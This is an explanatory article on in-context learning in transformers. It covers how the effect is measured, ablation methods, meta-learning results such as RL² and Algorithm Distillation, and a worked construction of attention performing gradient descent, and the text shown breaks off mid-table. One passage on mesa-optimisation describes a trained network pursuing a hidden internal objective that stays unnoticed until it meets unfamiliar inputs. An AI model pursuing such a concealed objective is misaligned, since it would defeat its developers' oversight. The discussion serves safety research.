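# In-context learning in transformers as learned optimisation, and the role of induction heads

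## What in-context learning is and how it is measured

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from earlier material in the same input, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. A short prompt is enough to show it:

```
The train was late and the seats were torn -> bar
She sang beautifully all evening -> foo
My order never turned up -> bar
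We laughed from start to finish -> foo
The hotel lost our booking twice -> bar
A lovely walk along the river -> foo
The heating broke on the first night ->
```

Someone reading this would finish the last line with "bar", because every complaint so far has been followed by "bar" and every compliment by "foo". A base model (a language model trained only to continue text) usually does the same. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model must have picked it up from the six finished lines rather than from training.

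Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave prompts of this kind to base models with three to four billion weights. With one example per label, the right label came out about 20% of the time. With two examples per label the rate was 60–80%, and with six it was 96%. (The 20% is worse than a coin toss because the model is free to write any word at all, and when no label has appeared twice it often writes neither of them.)

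The labels are invented because a model given "positive" and "negative" could ignore the pairing in the examples and label the last sentence from what it already knew about those two words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced the ordinary labels in standard classification tasks with "foo" and "bar". Small models of that time lost much of their accuracy, while large ones lost little. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion weights and rose well above it only at 540 billion. Simple labelling needs far fewer weights. Gao and Gao found that a model with 0.6 billion weights preferred the right invented label, though only weakly. The right label was about 1.4 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 11 times in an 8-billion-weight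 model of the same family.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it on a large body of text by adjusting its weights so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. The loss at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 nats, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The training objective contains no term for learning from examples in the input, so a model acquires any such ability because it helps to predict text.

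Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that much later work has adopted. The network keeps one long vector, the residual stream, at each token position, and this vector starts as a representation of the token there. Every layer reads the vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result to the vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A last linear map turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

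The layers are either multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately, or attention layers, which move information between positions. The first six lines of the prompt can therefore affect the seventh only through the attention layers. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

A head works as follows. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. From it the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$s are matrices of weights. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including it, turns the comparisons into attention weights, and writes a weighted sum of the values:

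$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns scores into weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula splits into two parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and in what form it outputs that information. Researchers can study the two parts separately.

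Linear attention drops the softmax, so that each earlier token contributes in direct proportion to a dot product:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while linear attention gives them weights of 2, 0 and 0. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so a softmax head must attend to something even when no position matches. Linear weights can be negative or all zero, and doubling a key doubles its contribution. This linearity makes the algebra far easier, which is why mathematical work on in-context learning often starts from linear attention, although GPT-3 and the models that Gao and Gao studied all use softmax.

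### Outer loop and inner loop

Gradient descent lowers a loss by many small changes to the weights, each in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With weights $w$, loss $L(w)$ and step size $\eta$, one step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

Training a language model repeats some refinement of this step on many batches of text. This is the outer loop, and its results stay in the weights. The inner loop is the adaptation that happens in the activations (the residual stream and everything the layers compute from it) while the trained network reads one input. This adaptation doesn't carry over to a new prompt, so the pairing of foo with compliments is lost.

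The terms come from meta-learning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied them to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and used "in-context learning" as the name for the inner loop. They meant it to cover both a model that learns a new task from scratch as it reads and a model that only recognises a task it saw in training. Much of the research since then has been about which of these happens. *Nested Learning* (2025) applies the term to any model that adapts to and learns from a given context, whatever its architecture or training objective.

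The inner and outer loops need not run the same algorithm. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the inner loop can have a different learning rate, a different update rule, or a bias towards different kinds of solution. So the fact that a network was trained with gradient descent is no evidence that it performs gradient descent on its prompt. Showing that it does requires evidence from the activations, or at least from behaviour that other algorithms would not produce.

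### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and a good deal of the disagreement about its mechanism comes from treating them as one.

Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers on a task when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They compared the result with one-shot accuracy (a single example) and zero-shot accuracy (only an instruction), because few-shot accuracy can be high even when the examples contribute little. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting, so most of its few-shot accuracy came from knowledge it already had. When the labels are arbitrary words such as foo and bar, the model has no prior knowledge of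 which label to use.

The in-context score ignores tasks altogether. It asks how much easier ordinary text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it:

$$\text{in-context score} = (\text{loss at the 50th token}) - (\text{loss at the 500th token})$$

averaged over many texts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, introduced this score. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, the 50th because by then the language and the type of document are clear, and the 500th because it lies near the end of a 512-token text. Other choices gave them much the same picture. They subtracted the other way round, which makes a better score more negative. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the sign so that higher is better, and the formula above follows them.

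An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. The top row gives the figures for a model, and the rows below give the figures for three altered versions of it. Accuracy is for a foo-and-bar task where guessing between the two labels gives 50%.

| Model (invented figures) | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | In-context score | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
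| Version A | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 90% |
| Version B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Version C | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 50% |

Version A has learned to use labelled examples, so its accuracy jumps. Its score doesn't change, because its predictions have improved by the same amount early and late in a text. Version B has become good at something that helps in long documents, such as repeating a character's surname once it has appeared, but this doesn't help with foo and bar. Version C hasn't improved at anything, but its score is better because it has become worse at predicting the start of a text.

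In real models, Olsson and colleagues found that the score climbs from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training and then hardly changes. A score of 0.4 nats means that the right token is about one and a half times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion weights. Yet Brown and colleagues, averaging over 42 benchmarks, found that few-shot accuracy rises steeply with size, and faster than zero-shot accuracy does. Larger models do get more out of their context, but Olsson and colleagues found that most of their advantage in loss arises within the first ten tokens, too early to affect a score that compares only positions 50 and 500. As in version C, disabling certain attention heads raised the score, apparently because it made ordinary prediction worse and so left more room for context to improve it.

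Few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. The score avoids that choice but combines every use of context into one number. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two across 12 language models, using ten examples per prompt for the accuracy and 10,000 texts for the score, and concluded that they measure very different things. A claim that some component "drives in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

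### Removing a part to see what it does

Such claims usually rest on ablation, in which the experimenter removes or replaces the output of a component, most often an attention head, and records how far the measure falls. Olsson and colleagues set the head's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This is simple, but later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar input. Yin and Steinhardt, like Gao and Gao, mainly used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over many prompts. This removes the head's prompt-specific information but keeps its average contribution. Yin and Steinhardt also tried zeros and the outputs of randomly chosen other heads, and their main findings held.

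An ablation means little without a control, since removing any twenty heads may do some damage. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers. Removing a head that the network normally uses may also do no damage, because other heads can take over. A lack of damage therefore shows only that the network can manage without the head.

### Four accounts, and why the answer matters

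Researchers have proposed four accounts of what the network does between the first line of such a prompt and the last.

- Training has produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, as in RL², a method in which reinforcement learning on many tasks leads a network with memory to carry out a reinforcement-learning procedure of its own in its activations.
- The attention layers perform gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, so that, as Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, put it, in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.
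- Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it, produce most of the effect by matching and copying.
- The model already knows a large stock of tasks from training and uses the examples to infer which of them it faces.

Some of these accounts are compatible. Gradient descent on the prompt would be one example of a second learning algorithm, and a network could infer the task with one set of heads and copy the answer with another.

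The choice between them matters for AI safety because of learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a network that itself searches for solutions that score well on an internal objective. Training adjusts the weights according to the network's predictions on training data and has no direct access to an internal objective. The network could therefore pursue an objective that training did not specify, and the mismatch might stay hidden until the network met inputs unlike its training data. Olsson and colleagues named in-context learning as an obvious place for such optimisation to occur, but reported that they had seen no evidence of it in the models they examined. They did not think that a harmless mechanism would settle the matter. Even if a prompt only locates a behaviour the model already had, that behaviour may be one that nobody wanted or tested for, and it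 is hard to predict which behaviour a long enough prompt will locate.

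## The view that training produces a second learning algorithm inside the network

The idea that a network can learn while its weights stay fixed goes back at least to 1990. For the next decade researchers mostly looked for such networks by evolutionary search, which was too slow for all but small networks. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) instead used gradient descent to train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next.

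Each training sequence came from a single function $f$, drawn from a family such as the quadratics in two variables. At step $j$ the network received an input $x_j$ together with $y_{j-1}$, the correct answer to the previous step, and had to output $y_j = f(x_j)$. Supplying $y_j$ at step $j$ would have let the network score perfectly by copying it to the output. Because each answer came one step late, the network could use it only for later predictions.

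The same $x$ has different answers in different sequences, so a network that looks only at $x_j$ does badly whatever its weights are. The penalty applies at every step, including the early ones. Gradient descent can lower it only by finding weights that extract information about $f$ from the pairs seen so far and keep it in the hidden state $s_j$:

$$s_j = u(s_{j-1}, x_j, y_{j-1}), \qquad \text{output}_j = v(s_j)$$

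After training, $u$ and $v$ are fixed and only $s_j$ changes. The hidden state then stores what the system has learned about the current function, as the weights do in ordinary machine learning.

A toy case shows that nothing mysterious is going on. Suppose every function has the form $y = wx$, with a different $w$ in each sequence. Let the hidden state hold the last $x$ and two running totals, $A = \sum xy$ and $B = \sum x^2$, and let the output be $(A/B)\,x_j$. If the first pair is (2, 6), then $A = 12$ and $B = 4$, and from then on the network outputs $3x$. If the first pair of another sequence is (2, −2), the same rule outputs $-x$. The rule contains neither 3 nor −1. (It is also not gradient descent. It computes the least-squares answer directly.)

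Two standard kinds of recurrent network failed at this even for simple Boolean functions, but a long short-term memory network (LSTM) succeeded. All the examples of a function are equally informative, so the network's state must preserve the first as well as the last, and an LSTM is designed to hold information over many steps. An LSTM with 5,373 weights, trained on 128 quadratic functions, could approximate new ones after about 35 examples. Six exact points determine such a function, so this was far from the most efficient procedure possible, though the researchers knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. The number of examples per function in training also affected the learned procedure. On a simpler family of functions, a network trained with 64 examples of each needed about 10 to learn a new one. With 1,000 examples of each, early errors mattered less in training,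 and the network needed about 50 but ended up more accurate.

### Which loop runs gradient descent

"Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent" (2001) uses gradient descent as the outer loop, which trains the network, and does not specify the inner algorithm that the network learns. The title is easy to misread as saying that the inner algorithm is itself gradient descent.

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, built a different kind of system. Their LSTM receives the gradient of another network's loss and outputs a change to that network's weights:

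$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t), \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network that is learning the task and $\phi$ for the weights of the LSTM. Ordinary gradient descent is the case where $g_t$ is the gradient times a negative constant. The LSTM beat four hand-designed optimisers at training a small classifier of handwritten digits. It still worked when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, but it failed when the classifier had a different activation function. In this system the inner loop does change weights, namely $\theta$, and the programmers compute the gradient and feed it to the LSTM.

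Later papers sometimes group the two designs together. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), for example, classes both as methods that make explicit updates to a separate model. But Hochreiter's networks had only three input units, for the two components of $x$ and the previous answer. They took no gradient as input and had no second network to update, which makes the 2001 design the closer ancestor of in-context learning.

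### RL², step by step

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training changes the agent so that it collects more of them. Normally the agent trains on one environment until it performs well there. Duan and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network on a distribution of environments.

1. Draw an environment at random, for example a maze with its target in a new place. The network plays a fixed number of episodes in it, each running from a starting position to an end. The whole series is a trial.
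2. At every time step, give the network the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network updates its hidden state and outputs a probability for each possible action.
3. When an episode ends, return the environment to a starting position but keep the hidden state. Reset the hidden state only when the trial ends and a new environment begins.
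4. Use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the expected total reward of a whole trial goes up, with later rewards slightly discounted.

The method depends on carrying the hidden state over from one episode to the next. A network that started each episode with a blank state would have to search the same maze again every time. The objective also has to cover the whole trial, because exploring a side corridor lowers reward in the current episode and raises it in a later one. An objective that scored each episode separately would train the network not to explore.

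A two-armed bandit is small enough to check this by hand. It consists of two slot machines, or arms, each of which pays 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. If the two probabilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an arm's expected payoff after $w$ wins in $m$ pulls is $(w+1)/(m+2)$. In a trial of four pulls, the network has used two on the left arm, winning once and losing once, so that arm's expected payoff is 2/4, or 1/2. The right arm, which it has never tried, also has an expected payoff of 1/2, so the arms are equally good for the next pull alone.

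Over the two pulls that remain, there is. If the network pulls right, it wins half the time, after which the right arm is worth 2/3 and is the one to pull again. The other half of the time it loses, and it should go back to the left arm at 1/2. The expected total is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 1.083$$

If it pulls left, a win brings that arm to 3/5 and a loss sends the network to the untried right arm at 1/2, for a total of

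$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.05$$

Weights that lead the network to try the unknown arm after this history earn about 0.033 more per trial, and over a great many trials the outer loop can pick up that difference without anyone programming a rule about exploring. To follow the best policy, the network needs to keep only four numbers in its hidden state (wins and pulls for each arm), along with a rough estimate of how many pulls are left.

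Duan and colleagues compared the trained networks with human-designed algorithms for the same problems. The table gives the total reward in some of their settings. The last two rows are for randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions, where actions also affect which state comes next.

| Problem | Random choice | Best hand-designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
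| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random environment, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environment, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² matches or slightly beats hand-designed algorithms when trials are short and falls behind when they are long. Many of those algorithms are designed to perform well in the long run, which leaves some room to beat them over ten episodes. On the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where RL² fell short, the same kind of network did as well as the best algorithm, the Gittins index, when it was trained to imitate that algorithm's choices. The network could therefore represent a better inner algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

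In the maze experiment, the network saw only first-person images and trained on 5-by-5 mazes, with two episodes in each. On new mazes of that size, it took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, counting only successful runs (over 99% of them). In 9-by-9 mazes, a size it had not trained on, it took 180.1 and 151.8 steps. The experiment compared only the network's own first and second attempts, with no other algorithm as a baseline. The network did not improve further after the second episode. When it continued to a fifth, its paths in the small mazes became slightly longer again. Sometimes it found the target in the first episode but searched for it afresh in the second. The figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

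### A learned algorithm unlike the one that trained it

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), but they focused more on environments with structure that an inner algorithm could exploit. In one set of bandits, the two arms gave a reward with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, so every pull gave information about both. If the two values are 0.75 and 0.25, one unrewarded pull of the left arm raises the probability that the right arm is the better one from 1/2 to 3/4, before anyone has tried it. A network trained on linked arms like these did better than a network trained on independent arms when both were tested on linked arms, and worse when both were tested on independent arms. Training on different tasks had built different assumptions into the two inner algorithms.

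As a control, Wang and colleagues also trained networks without the reward input. With its weights frozen, a network can learn which arm gives rewards only from that input, and these networks performed at chance.

Their most striking experiment used a task from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to room X with probability 0.75 and to room Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 has these odds reversed. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes from one episode to the next. If the agent takes action 1, lands in Y, and gets a reward, a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 1, because it only records how well each action has turned out. A model-based learner also takes into account where the actions lead, so it switches to action 2, which is more likely to lead to Y.

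The outer loop in this experiment was a model-free algorithm, yet the trained network switched, and its choices had the full model-based pattern. Other experiments in the paper also showed differences between the inner and outer algorithms. When payoffs drifted during an episode, the network adapted faster in episodes with faster drift, as if it were adjusting its own learning rate. In a bandit where one low-paying arm revealed which other arm was best, the network pulled the revealing arm first and the best one immediately after. Two standard bandit algorithms could not use this information.

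The paper rightly cautions that a model-free system can make the same choices on the two-step task if it represents the situation in a suitable way, and suggests that its network may have done so. The probability that each action led to each room was the same in every episode, so training could have put a habit into the weights, such as "after a reward in Y, take action 2", which the network would follow without consulting any model. Behaviour on this task shows that the inner procedure differs from the outer one, but it cannot show that the network plans.

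### From recurrent networks to transformers

The inner loop that Brown and colleagues described in GPT-3 resembles Hochreiter's experiment in more than vocabulary. During training, a language model predicts a token and then receives the actual next token as input. This gives it the correct answer to its previous prediction, which Hochreiter and colleagues had to add to the input by hand. A transformer has no hidden state to pass along, but its attention heads can read the keys and values at every earlier position, and these serve as its memory.

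RL² trains its network to collect reward, but a language model is trained only to predict. Laskin, Wang and colleagues showed in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) that training on prediction can be enough to produce a learning algorithm inside the network. They ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved the complete learning histories, from the early, unskilled episodes to the later, skilled ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in those histories. The transformer never acted in an environment during training, and it received rewards only as input, not as something to maximise.

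Predicting a learner's next action well requires knowing how good the learner is at that point in its history and how it is about to improve. The transformer therefore improved by trial and error in a new task, with its weights frozen and its own attempts filling its context. One task was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares in which the agent must find a key and then a door, neither of which it can see. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of the room's 6,561 versions in training and came close to the best possible score on mostly new ones. The transformer matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in a three-dimensional maze.

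Two controls show that the ability came from training on a record of learning across episodes. In the first, a second transformer trained only on expert play failed to explore or improve in most tasks. The second control varied the length of the context. Improvement across episodes first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. A context that covers only the current episode contains no evidence of improvement from one episode to the next.

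The inner algorithm also differed from the one that had produced the data in that it needed much less experience. One reason is that the source algorithms ran many copies of the agent in parallel, while each saved history followed a single copy that benefited from what the others had learned. In another experiment, the transformer trained on only every tenth episode of a history and learned to improve faster than the agent it had imitated.

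How far this carries over to text is uncertain. Some documents record people getting better at something, such as a long thread in which programmers track down a bug. Most are probably finished work, which is closer to the expert data that failed.

### When a transformer learns and when it only recognises

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) measured how many tasks a network must see before it learns new ones, which the earlier experiments left open. They made each task from the same set of images of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels of all the images with one random linear map and shuffling the labels, so that "3" might mean the digit seven. This let them make as many tasks as they liked. The transformer read a sequence of images from one task, each paired with the correct label of the previous image, as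 in Hochreiter's setup.

The result depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all, so it classified even the first image correctly and did not improve within a sequence. With more tasks, accuracy rose within a sequence, but only on tasks from the training set, because the transformer was identifying which of those tasks it had been given. With still more tasks and a large enough model, accuracy also rose on unseen tasks, including tasks made from pictures of clothing instead of digits. This generalisation required at least 8,192 training tasks.

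After 99 labelled examples of a new digit task, the transformer classified the hundredth correctly 73.7% of the time. An ordinary network that took a gradient step after each example was right 70.3% of the time. On images of clothing the gap was wider, at 62.2% against 50.8%. On small colour photographs the transformer reached 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. So the inner algorithm was general enough to work on unfamiliar kinds of images, but it did poorly on hard ones.

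An LSTM trained the same way reached 25.4% accuracy on the digits. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this to memory size. When they gave different architectures memories of about the same size, the architectures learned about equally well, despite having very different numbers of weights. A transformer's memory grows with every token it reads, whereas an LSTM has to store everything in one fixed-length vector.

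During training, the loss could also stay almost flat for some 35,000 steps and then drop sharply. Making one task much more frequent than the rest removed the flat stretch by giving the transformer something easy to memorise first. The paper suggests that natural language may contain many such easy sub-tasks, which might help explain why language models learn in context without anyone designing their training for it.

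Language models are hard to classify because a transformer in the middle regime, which only recognises familiar tasks, improves with more examples just as a real learner does. Only tasks that are certainly new can distinguish the two, and it is hard to be sure that a task is new to a model trained on much of the web. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) identifies this overlap between training and test data as an open problem, and instead trains transformers on several small, separate collections of data, where the experimenter controls what the network has seen.

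### Do RL²'s conditions hold for a language model?

The boldest statement of the view is *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from Conjecture, a London AI safety company. Conjecture treats Hochreiter's result, RL² and in-context learning in language models as the same phenomenon in different settings. The post gives four conditions for RL² to emerge: the agent's observations correlate with reward, they correlate with its past actions, the agent has a memory that persists through time, and it trains on a distribution of tasks. Conjecture argues that nearly all reinforcement learning meets these conditions by default. It does not check them against next-token pretraining, where some fit better than others.

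*Memory* is the easy part, because attention provides it until the context ends. As in RL², the memory is then reset, so nothing carries over to the next document.

The condition of *a distribution of tasks* also holds, at least loosely. Documents differ in language, subject, author and format, and the opening of a document helps to predict the rest. But this condition is easy to meet. Conjecture counts a single maze as a distribution if the agent's starting position varies, and concedes that the argument is somewhat pedantic. Kirsch's transformers met the condition in all three regimes, including the one in which they memorised everything and learned nothing from the examples. The results depended on the number of tasks, and there is no agreed way to count the tasks in text.

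Pretraining has no reward, so the phrase *observations that correlate with reward* has to be reinterpreted. The nearest equivalent to reward is the loss, but the model never receives its loss as an input. It does receive the correct next token, which is more informative than a reward because it shows what the model should have predicted, while a reward of 0 shows a bandit player only that this pull failed. A complication specific to transformers is that the finished prediction at a position exists only after the last layer, where no layer at a later position can read it. If the network compares its predictions with the correct tokens, it has to use unfinished predictions from lower layers or compute the predictions again.

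Pretraining lacks *observations that correlate with past actions*. The next token comes from the document whatever the model has predicted, so the model's output doesn't affect what it reads. The model therefore gains nothing by exploring, and exploration distinguishes RL² from Hochreiter's experiment. Algorithm Distillation avoids this problem because its data show another agent's actions and their consequences, as text also does to some extent. The missing observations also appear when a developer later trains the model by reinforcement learning on text it has written.

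Pretraining is therefore much closer to Hochreiter's experiment than to RL². This affects what we should expect to find inside a language model. Hochreiter's setup rewards a network for inferring a function from examples, which is very different from an agent experimenting to achieve a goal.

A more basic difficulty is that the view can be true by definition. Kirsch and colleagues call a function a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as it sees more examples. By that standard, every model that learns in context contains a learning algorithm, and so does the toy rule with two running totals. The experiments with RL² and its successors go further, showing that trained networks can handle new tasks using procedures their designers never wrote. But this evidence comes from behaviour, and many different procedures could produce the same behaviour. Saying more about a transformer requires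 naming a particular algorithm and finding it in the activations.

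## The view that attention layers perform gradient descent on the prompt

One candidate for the inner algorithm is gradient descent, which researchers have looked for mainly in transformers trained on linear regression. In regression, unlike in ordinary text, they can calculate the best possible answer to every prompt. They can also calculate the answer each candidate algorithm would give, and compare the transformer's output with both numerically.

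### Learning a function from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced a set-up that much of the later work follows. A prompt has the form

$$(x_1, f(x_1),\; x_2, f(x_2),\; \ldots,\; x_k, f(x_k),\; x_{\text{query}})$$

and the model has to output $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Each $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The function is $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is another list of 20 random numbers and is new in every prompt.

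They trained a transformer from scratch on only such prompts. The model had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million weights, and it followed the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Its tokens were vectors instead of words, and its output was a single number. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each and covered 32 million different functions.

Twenty exact examples are enough to determine $w$. The standard method, least squares, chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and takes the shortest such vector if several fit equally well. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, least squares has an error of 0 with 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. The transformer also did about as well as least squares with fewer than 20 examples, when no method can recover $w$.

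Memory of the training functions can't explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2. A transformer they trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did nearly as well as the original, although the best of those vectors would leave an error of about 0.5. In Kirsch's terms, these transformers learn new tasks rather than merely recognising old ones.

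The learned procedure also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, every example had the same pattern of plus and minus signs across its 20 numbers, while the query almost always had a different one. With 40 examples, the error was 0.004. Tripling the size of $w$ raised the error to only 0.028, but tripling the size of the inputs raised it to 0.58, so the procedure depends on inputs of roughly the size it was trained on.

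Garg and colleagues then trained a separate transformer for each of three harder families of functions, again with 20 input numbers.

| Family of functions | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 non-zero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network) |

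Lasso is least squares with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It has no closed-form solution and normally takes many rounds of computation, yet the transformer roughly matched it in a single pass. XGBoost is a widely used program for learning trees. Its error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, the only thing these trees depend on. The transformer still did much better, but it had trained on this kind of tree, whereas XGBoost is a general tool. In the last row, the comparison method trained a network of the right shape on the 100 examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

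These results don't identify the algorithm, but one of the weaker baselines narrows the possibilities. It estimates $w$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples, where $y_i = f(x_i)$, which is equivalent to one step of gradient descent from $w = 0$ with a step size of 1. The 12-layer transformer's error was far lower, so if it runs gradient descent on the prompt, it must take more than one such step, or better ones.

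### One gradient step as one attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single layer of linear attention can take a gradient step. Suppose that a linear model predicts $Wx$, and that its loss on the $N$ examples in the prompt is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is then

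$$W \leftarrow W - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\, x_i^{\top}$$

This $W$ is not one of the transformer's own weights, and no token contains it. But a prediction doesn't require $W$ itself. It requires only the effect of the change, $\Delta W$, on a particular input $x$:

$$\Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention. A linear attention head with query $x$, keys $x_i$ and the errors $y_i - Wx_i$ as values computes the effect of one gradient step.

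A further step has to start from the result of this one, so the network needs some record of $\Delta W$. The construction keeps that record in the targets:

$$\lVert (W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = \lVert W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) \rVert^2$$

Adding $\Delta W$ to $W$ changes the errors in the same way as subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$. For example, if the target is 2, raising the prediction from 0 to 1 leaves an error of 1, as does keeping the prediction at 0 and lowering the target to 1. The layer can therefore leave $W$ at its initial value $W_0$, update the targets instead, and pass them to the next layer, which can apply the same rule again.

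Each token has to hold a whole pair, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. Von Oswald and colleagues then set the matrices of the attention head to

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and discard $y$. The value matrix computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, and the output projection $W_O$ scales the sum. Adding the result to the residual stream gives

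$$(x_j,\; y_j) \leftarrow (x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j)$$

The query token goes through the same update. It starts as $(x_{\text{query}}, -W_0 x_{\text{query}})$, and its second entry becomes $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{query}}$, so flipping the sign at the end gives the updated model's prediction. The query has no target, so the head excludes it from its sum over keys and values.

In a simple example, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3, with $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$. The pairs follow $y = 2x$, so the right answer is 6. At the query token, the dot products with the two keys are $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, and the two values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is $3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4) = -30$. Multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.1$ gives −3, so the prediction is 3. The same layer also lowers the two targets from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2.

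| | First pair | Second pair | Query token | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
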